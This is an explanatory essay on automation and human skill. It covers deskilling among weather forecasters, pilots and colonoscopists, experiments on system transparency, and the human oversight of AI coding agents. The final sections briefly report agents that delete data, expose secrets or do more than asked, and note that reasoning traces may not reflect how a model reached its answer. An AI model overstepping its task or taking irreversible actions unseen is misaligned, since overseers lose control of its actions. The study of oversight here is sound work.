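Losing a skill matters less if the machine no longer needs correcting. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues measured how much forecasters at a US national centre improved on several kinds of guidance. For rain, they used the threat score, which is the area where heavy rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the area where it was forecast, observed or both. A perfect forecast scores 1.

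For forecasts of at least an inch of rain over the coming day, the human forecasters scored 20 to 40 per cent higher than the two main American models over about two decades, and 5 to 15 per cent higher than the best European model from 2008 to 2012. One of the American models' scores rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that rate, the model would have needed about 13 more years to match the forecasters' score.

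However, the forecasters could not beat a program that combined many simulations and corrected for their usual errors. In 2012 its scores for an inch of rain did not differ significantly from theirs. The same was true for three inches or more, extreme events where people might have hoped to keep an advantage. The best automated guidance also matched or beat the forecasters on maximum temperature.

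The correction for temperature is simple. The computer keeps an estimate of how far each model tends to be out and updates it with each new error:

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest error

If a model has been running 3 degrees too warm and its latest forecast was 5 degrees too warm, the computer raises its estimate of the bias to 3.04 degrees and subtracts that from the next forecast. In 1977, Snellman hoped that forecasters would weigh such biases themselves. A newcomer who sees only corrected forecasts has less reason to learn how the model goes wrong.

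These results don't look like a decline in skill, since the forecasters' lead over the European model nearly doubled in five years. But they also had better guidance, and their yearly scores for rain rose and fell closely with those of the American models (correlations of 0.91 and 0.88). Improving forecasts can hide a decline in what the forecasters themselves contribute.

If the guidance is as good as the forecaster, losing the ability to beat it matters mainly on days when the guidance is badly wrong and somebody has to notice. Novak and colleagues found that when forecasters changed MOS temperatures by at least 8°F, they generally improved them a lot, so people can sometimes tell when a big correction is needed. But a yearly average is little help in judging how well they would do this after a decade of rarely trying.

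Since then, artificial intelligence has given forecasters both more advice and more data. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, accept that the new tools may surpass human forecasters in accuracy, and ask whether editing an automated forecast is really forecasting. They also warn that so many new AI systems, data and displays may cause data overload.

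In *Towards a Future Forecast Process* (2024), Steven Ramsdale of Britain's Met Office writes that forecasters become very good at recognising weather patterns without looking at all the available data, but that under pressure they may rely on familiar sources that aren't the most valuable. He proposes using machine learning to direct them to the places, times and hazards that need attention. This would save reading time, but the machine would then do part of the work of building a picture of the weather, which the experts in Pliske's study did themselves.

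Forecasters also judge the new tools, which they can do well only if they still know what a good forecast looks like. In an American government trial in spring 2026, hundreds of them rated AI forecasts of severe storms, according to *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models* (2026), OpenSnow's account of its own success.

Automated advice is the most likely cause of any decline in weather forecasters' skill. Forecasters did better within months when someone gave them a reason to improve on the advice, and within two weeks when someone removed most of it. Data overload may also have contributed, and the results of Project Phoenix don't rule it out. There is little direct evidence that forecasters lost skills through lack of practice.

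### Sixteen airline pilots

Pilots provide better evidence that some skills fade. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. They had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks, such as remembering procedures and tracking which steps came next. The researchers knew how well each person had flown before the break, so they could tell whether a skill had faded or the person had never had it.

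Automation does much of the work of flying an airliner. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. They had flown an average of 17,844 hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. All 16 had received considerable training in flying by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised it at least sometimes with all automatic aids off, and none ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

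Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying skills as rusty but largely intact. Without the autopilot, the pilots sometimes strayed from the assigned speed or altitude, but during arrival and approach they did not do significantly worse than with it on.

Navigation without the computer went much worse, although the pilots had not forgotten how to use the equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what should happen next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway has to climb away. Six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb without any of these mistakes.

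Casner told Inside Science what this requires: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." The picture is what Bainbridge called working storage, and the navigation computer's map normally supplies much of it.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of failed instruments and introduced three faults. They recorded how many of the 16 pilots noticed, checked and diagnosed each fault.

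| | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was wrong | All airspeed readings were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but far fewer understood the altimeter and heading faults in time to avoid the consequences. The cockpit had a working altimeter and heading indicator elsewhere. All five pilots who didn't look at another altimeter strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no gauge showed the right speed, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved it.

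About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight when automation is on get less mental practice, so their skills fade more. That is plausible, but inattentive people might also make more mistakes whatever their history with automation. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 16 pilots.

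The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown for years without automation. It tested them once, so it can't show how quickly they would have recovered. It also made the work unusually hard, since most of the pilots did not know the airport and the second pilot, unlike a real copilot, would not point out problems or offer advice. Pilots who said they practised recognising puzzling instrument readings did no better on the faults, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

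Even so, lack of practice is the most likely cause here. The mental skills that failed were the same kind that had faded in the 1971 study, and none of the pilots had practised beacon navigation. Taking too little part while the computer navigated probably contributed, because close monitoring would have given them mental practice. The amount of data explains little, because the pilots had fewer displays to read when they made these mistakes. They also no longer had automated advice that could mislead them.

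### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A colonoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate goes with better cancer prevention. AI systems now analyse the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, these systems raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

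Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI once they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether the system was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

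Before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

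The decline was 12.1 points at the centre with the highest starting rate, but the published counts imply less than one point at the centre with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the steep falls could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 among the 14 men, a difference for which the researchers have no explanation.

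The study drew letters to the journal, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Another objection came from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, in comments to Science Media Centre UK that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) also published. He pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the decline. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to Poland suspending its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists.

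This is a serious rival explanation, because doctors in a hurry may look less carefully. Doctors do most of their looking while withdrawing the camera, so the time they spent on this would help to test the explanation, but the researchers had no record of it. The patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of them. All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of each other, and the study included no centres without AI for comparison, so it can't separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed that winter.

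The rate on days when the AI was on doesn't settle the matter. It was 25.3 per cent, higher than on days without AI but still lower than before its introduction. If exposure to AI had made doctors less careful, the AI might have made up for only part of the loss. If they were overworked or their patients had fewer adenomas, the AI might have done the same. (Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 22.4 and 25.3 per cent about one time in five.)

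Budzyń and colleagues point out that if working with AI makes doctors worse on days without it, earlier trials that compared the two kinds of day exaggerated the benefit of AI. In that case, the days without AI were not a fair sample of ordinary practice.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that they saw "a genuine change in behavior". In the paper they suggest that people who come to rely on AI may be less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them.

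If AI did cause the decline, this account is more plausible than lack of practice. The doctors had decades of experience, and after the AI arrived they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it. Skills that lasted for decades are unlikely to fade in three months of regular use. The doctors would be more like Carla, except that they had stopped looking as carefully even when they knew the machine was off. Data overload is an unlikely cause, since the AI only adds a marker to a picture the doctor is already watching, but an overload of patients is a real possibility.

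Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. If the trial ended with several months without AI, researchers could use weekly detection rates to tell whether doctors' skill had faded or they had merely stopped using it. An unused skill should return within days once doctors had a reason to concentrate, but a faded one should take longer.

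## Does showing more of a system's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

The colonoscopy system marks a spot on the screen, and the doctor has to decide whether to believe it. A system could also show its reasons, but that would give the doctor more to read. In most experiments, people who saw more of a system's reasoning judged the system at least as well as people who saw less, which is good evidence against a simple rule that more data means less understanding. However, in one large and careful series of experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its big mistakes.

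### What a system can show

Transparency covers several kinds of information. A scheme that many researchers use distinguishes what the system is doing, why it is doing it and what it expects to happen, and often adds how sure it is. A program that controls the inlet valve of the 1,000-litre tank might show all four:

| Kind of information | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Present action | Opening the inlet valve further |
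| Reasons | The level is 72 per cent and the target is 80 |
| Forecast | The level will reach 80 per cent in four minutes |
| Uncertainty | The gauge may be wrong by two percentage points |

The first three correspond to the levels of situation awareness, except that they describe the program as well as the tank. They are not equally useful for catching a mistake. If the tank has a leak, the stated reason won't reveal it, because it is still true that the level is 72 per cent and the target is 80. The forecast can reveal the leak, because the operator can check in four minutes whether it came true.

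### Seventeen experiments

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed experiments from safety-critical work. Of 1,714 search results, 17 experiments met the review's criteria. Each compared a system that showed less about itself with one that showed more. Nine came from military settings, such as supervising uncrewed aircraft.

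Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Five found an improvement, although two of these had mixed results. The other four found no effect, and none of the nine found a decline.

Showing more of the system's reasoning added little to people's workload. Two experiments found an increase. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they mainly rated physical demand higher, which the researchers attributed to having more text to read. Four studies found that workload fell, perhaps because people no longer had to work out for themselves what the machine was doing.

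The most relevant experiments asked people to accept or reject a machine's proposals, some of which were wrong. Three found that people were better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones when they saw more of the machine's reasoning, and one found no effect. Seeing more of the reasoning made some people answer faster and others more slowly.

These results count against the idea that extra information is harmful in itself. But 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without relevant expertise, and some were small, with as few as ten participants. Some experiments measured awareness by asking participants to rate their own. One experiment used both self-ratings and questions about the actual situation, and only the questions showed an improvement.

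In one experiment, airline pilots checked a flight planner's proposed diversions less when they could see more of its reasoning. The drop in checking alone doesn't show whether the display had already answered their questions or the pilots were complacent.

Experts did not always benefit from seeing more of what the automation was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activity next to the pumps and valves it was controlling, and operators noticed more faults and responded to them faster. In the third, an automated system ran the whole plant, and separate screens described its activities. Operators with these screens noticed fewer faults and verified less information than operators without them.

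Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate screens drew their attention. This is plausible, but the third experiment changed the kind of automation as well as the layout, so the screens may not be the only cause.

Some later evidence comes from professional ship navigators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 of them to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this kind of work affected situation awareness and performance but not mental workload, and recommends making such systems transparent.

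### Twenty-four Army aviators

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory also used to recommend transparency. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* and called transparency crucial. A year later the laboratory published an experiment and advised designers to hide the automation's reasoning from pilots by default. The experiment's published scores only partly support this advice.

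Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flying hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, keeping a moving circle on a target, answering radio calls and managing fuel. A program estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. It could take over a task when the estimate rose too high and hand one back when the estimate fell too low.

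In the experiment's transparent condition, a panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change, and let the aviators adjust some of the program's settings. The opaque condition had no panel. Under both conditions, the program suggested each handover and left the decision to the aviator in some sessions, and made the change itself in others. Every aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. The researchers also froze the simulation at intervals to ask the aviators about the current situation.

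Average scores were as follows. The first three rows run from 0 to 1, and higher is better in every row except the last.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
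| Response to warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload rating afterwards (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened comprehension and projection. Their scores support only the conclusion about comprehension. Aviators with the panel did much better at projection, multitasked more efficiently and responded better to the lights, and all three differences were statistically significant. Workload ratings barely differed.

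The contradiction may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload, and then seem to have read some of the reversed scores as if higher meant better. Swapped labels on the transparent and opaque columns wouldn't explain the contradiction, because the conclusions about projection and multitasking would then be right but the one about comprehension would be wrong.

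With the panel, comprehension fell mostly in forced handovers, from 0.70 to 0.57. When aviators decided on the handover themselves, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. Making the decision affected comprehension more than hiding the panel did, which fits the out-of-the-loop research better than it fits data overload. But one comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated, and people probably remember that better if they pressed the switch themselves.

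The projection scores have a similar weakness. One question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with predicting what the automation will do. The researchers also deliberately made the program only about 80 per cent reliable but did not report how many of its errors the aviators caught, so the experiment provides some evidence about awareness but very little about error detection.

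### An apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) present clearer evidence of harm in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments, in which 3,800 members of the public, recruited online, estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a computer model.

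Everyone using the model saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They also saw the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied. For some people the model used two of the facts, and for others it used all eight. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the prediction. The two-fact formula was:

predicted price = fixed amount + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

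This works well for ordinary apartments, where a second bathroom usually comes with more bedrooms. But it badly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The eight-fact formula has the same flaw. The researchers put an apartment like this at the end of the test to see whether people would correct the price.

In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the four versions and another 252 had no model. The model's users guessed each prediction before seeing it. People who could see the two-fact formula guessed best, so they understood how the model worked. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

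People who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment than people who didn't, and so corrected the mistake less (p = 0.003). The difference appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula didn't reliably change how far people departed from the prediction in either experiment.

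The prediction alone also misled people. Those who had no model gave lower prices for both unusual apartments than those who had one. People moved their estimates towards the prediction they saw, and for the more unusual apartment, they moved them further when they also saw the formula.

### Was this data overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much numerical detail that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Their last two experiments offer some support for this.

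In the third experiment, 999 people priced every apartment before they saw the model. Those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. Pricing the apartments first may have made them notice the bathrooms. But the first two experiments also differed in that people's guesses at the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their final estimates. When the model overpriced an apartment, people who could see the formula guessed its high prediction well, and having that number in view may have pulled their final estimates up.

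The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. It used only the two-fact model and tested two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, one of them just 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination. Without the message, people who saw the formula again made smaller corrections than those who didn't. With it, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Earlier guesses therefore can't fully explain the smaller corrections, and people who saw the formula do seem to have overlooked the bathrooms.

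The evidence that the *amount* of information caused this is weaker. The formula in the fourth experiment contained only three numbers. If volume were the problem, the eight-fact formula should also have made people much worse at spotting mistakes than the two-fact one, but the researchers had seen no strong effect of this kind. People with the eight-fact formula did price ordinary apartments least accurately, but the researchers noticed this when exploring the data and had not predicted it.

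A warning would also help if the formula had distracted people from the bedrooms or persuaded them that the price made sense. Both explanations fit the results at least as well as overload does. The warning may not have closed the gap completely, since a smaller difference could have remained for the 350-square-foot apartment (p = 0.10).

These participants were paid a dollar or two for a short task, and a New York estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms whether or not they saw a formula. Even so, the experiments show that people can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still fail to see that the output is wrong.

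### Reading a language model's working

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. This text can be much longer and more persuasive than a pricing formula, and it doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find errors in flawed chains of thought. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was faulty. People who agreed with the answer and trusted the model more were less likely to detect errors. Omissions in the reasoning were the hardest errors to notice.

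These are associations, so we cannot infer from them whether the same people would have caught more mistakes without the reasoning. Trust is still a poor substitute for error detection, because the people most satisfied with the model were also the most likely to miss its mistakes.

Ratings of clarity also don't show whether readers can catch mistakes. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four kinds of trace, each with a separate group of readers. When asked whether they had understood the reasoning, readers of DeepSeek R1's raw traces gave an average rating of 3.46, while readers of summaries of the same traces gave 4.55. A summary is evidently easier to follow, but that may be because it omits the step that was wrong. A reader can also follow a text easily and still misunderstand it, as the title of *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from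 AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) suggests.

Even a measure of accuracy can hide the effect on error detection. Suppose people review 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Answers alone | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 84 |

People who see the reasoning make more correct decisions overall because they reject fewer good answers, but they catch only 30 per cent of the mistakes instead of 50 per cent. If a missed mistake could burst a tank, the overall improvement does not justify missing more of them. An experiment on reasoning traces should therefore randomly assign people to see answers with or without the reasoning, and report rejections of right and wrong answers separately. The 2025 studies of trust and clarity cannot replace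 that comparison.

Some developers are trying to make reasoning traces easier to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool for finding errors in them. To design it, the researchers surveyed nine experienced users, eight of whom said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. The survey shows that these users want to inspect the reasoning, but not whether doing so helps them find errors.

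In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know more about how the system made its decisions, and some preferred to learn its strengths and weaknesses so that they could look for undeserved marks. Overseers who know a system's strengths and weaknesses can read less because they know where to look, whereas an explanation for each of the 82 answers would give them more to read.

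### Checking an answer or reading a defence of it

The proposal experiments and the apartment experiments gave people different things to work with, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In one of the military experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people used a list of criteria to choose the better of two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle to search an area. The plans differed in travel time, search time and fuel use. In another, people looked for plans that broke rules they had already been given. When people know what requirements a good answer must meet, information about the machine's plan can help them test it.

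The apartment formula did not supply a test of this kind. Its arithmetic was correct, but it left out how the number of bathrooms compared with the number of bedrooms. The readers in *Critical or Compliant?* also had most trouble with omissions. People following an argument can judge whether each step is sound, but they need outside knowledge to notice that a step is missing.

In the apartment experiments, that knowledge came from the warning message or, probably, from people's own earlier estimates. For the tank, it could come from an overview display that shows the expected level beside the actual one. This one extra number would expose a leak that the program's stated reason would not. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on people than prescriptive ones. This fits the same idea,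 because a description gives people something to compare with the advice.

Layout and timing affect whether people make the comparison. The nuclear operators did better when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it concerned than when they had to consult other screens. People in the apartment experiments seemed to do better if they formed an opinion before seeing the formula. The pilots who received a suggested route at the start of a case had no chance to form their own opinion first.

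Expertise and time matter too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed an apartment that their model would price badly, and they found one by reading the model's formula, which showed that it put far too much value on an extra bathroom when nothing else changed. Seeing the same formula made hurried members of the public worse at correcting this mistake.

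## What happens when AI systems produce more than their overseers can read?

When AI systems produce more than people can read, some of their work goes ahead with little or no human attention. The best evidence comes from programming, where AI agents now write much of the code at some companies. At one company that doubled its output, the share of changes that human reviewers commented on fell by almost half. Nobody has yet measured how many mistakes people miss as a result.

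Watching a coding agent differs from watching a tank. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, for example by editing files and running commands.

### No expected level

The tank operator noticed that fifty litres were missing because she could calculate what the level should be. A developer who asks an agent to build a payment page can't work out in advance what the code should look like, because many different programs would do the job and next week's task will be something else. Automated tests can check that a program gives the right results, but only in the cases somebody thought of. Beyond that, the developer has to compare the code with what she had in mind.

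She also has to watch what the agent does while it works. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that an agent can delete data with a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

The developer has more control over timing than the operator. Liquid keeps entering the tank whether or not anyone has read the gauges, but a team can hold back a code change until somebody has read it, and an agent can stop and ask for permission. Excess output therefore tends to build up in a queue, and people have to choose between letting the queue grow and reading less.

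Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose. A typical session had about four instructions, or 40 minutes of reading. The users best able to judge the output also had the most to read, since those whom the company's software rated as experts got about 3,200 words per instruction, while novices got about 600.

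A user may not need to read every word, but code usually takes longer to read than prose. The agent also works much faster than the user can read. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops.

The amount of reading grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent produces 2,400 words every 20 minutes (an invented rate), which takes half an hour to read for every hour the agent runs. One person who does nothing but read could keep up with at most two agents.

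| Agents | Hours of reading created per hour | Share she can read | Chance that she reads both sides of a conflict | Pairs of agents that could conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 28 |
| 20 | 10 | 10% | 1% | 190 |

Conflicts matter when agents work on the same program, because a change can be sound by itself and still break something another agent has written. If each of the 190 pairs in the last row had one conflict, and she chose what to read at random, she would read both sides of about two of the conflicts.

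### A company doubles its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company as its output grows. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can read and discuss before someone merges it into the shared code.

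The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated that AI had multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46, though they were more confident that AI had raised output than of how much. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

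The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Had a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
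| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

### Weaker oversight or only more work?

Reviewers commented on more pull requests, even though the percentage they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. As a rough estimate from the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

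Individual reviewers seem to have reached a limit. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers who approved silently may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, and AI tools may already have pointed out the obvious problems. But AI-written changes probably did not give people less to discuss, because these changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging.

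Some of the decline came from a policy change late in the period, when the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Nobody had asked the reviewers to read those changes, so this part of the decline wasn't due to complacency.

He and colleagues looked for signs that more faulty code was getting through. One sign would be more reverts, which undo earlier changes, but their share of pull requests fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than after merging other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. They were apparently busier in general, and not especially busy fixing mistakes.

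The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They do not rule out slower damage, because their measures miss many defects, failures in use and hard-to-maintain code. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert or fix it, and people who read less may notice fewer faults. The number of undiscovered faults could therefore grow while the rate of reverts stays steady.

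He and colleagues also call the merge rate "essentially flat", though it fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which means the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Reviewers may have rejected more bad work, or developers may have abandoned more of what their agents wrote.

Human oversight of the average change weakened, in that the share of changes with a human reviewer and the share with a human comment both fell, even though the number of each rose. Whether the company became worse at catching mistakes depends on how well the AI reviewers did, which the study didn't measure.

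Engineers also learn how a program works by reviewing their colleagues' changes to it. If the company left code review to an AI that caught every defect, it may have sound code that few of its engineers understand, and find this out only when the program fails and someone has to repair it without an adequate mental model. This is only a prediction. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what its developers could spend on it, so other companies may not have seen such a large shift.

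### What people approve while an agent works

A coding agent asks its user for permission when it wants to run a command or change a file, usually before anyone reviews its code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Users who accept 93 per cent of requests are not necessarily tired. Suppose that 1,000 requests include ten harmful ones (again, the numbers are invented). A careful user refuses those ten and another 60 that are harmless but not what she wanted, so she accepts 93 per cent. A user who refuses 70 at random also accepts 93 per cent, but lets through about nine of the ten harmful ones.

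Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This measure is broad, since it would include someone who approves file searches without a close look but studies every deletion. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This is more troubling, although heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

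Most of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising the agents mentally demanding. The sample was not representative. The researchers found only 203 of the 583 submissions usable, and rejected 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly. In five submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. Another rejected submission contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:".

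Fatigue isn't the only reason people approve things they shouldn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets an agent act without asking. In 31, the request had told the user too little, and some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains, and the request doesn't show it. The indicator light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the command to the valve, had a similar fault. Reading such a request more slowly would not help. (Since these were reports of trouble, they can't show how often automatic approval works out well.)

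An overseer who approves an agent's actions one at a time can also miss that the agent has taken on the wrong job, because each request may look acceptable on its own. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

### Fatigue or a better way of watching?

Anthropic's records show that people who have used Claude Code more often both approve more automatically and interrupt more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

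Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the extra interruptions are a sign of active monitoring.

A good argument for working this way is that when a mistake is easy to undo, checking the result afterwards can take much less work than checking every step. The company also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. But that is still about 8,000 actions, and a user who has turned off permission requests may not notice one before it happens. The company used its own model to classify the actions, and it couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand.

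*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic's figures show experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns nearly doubles the rate of intervention, but amounts to only four more turns in every hundred.

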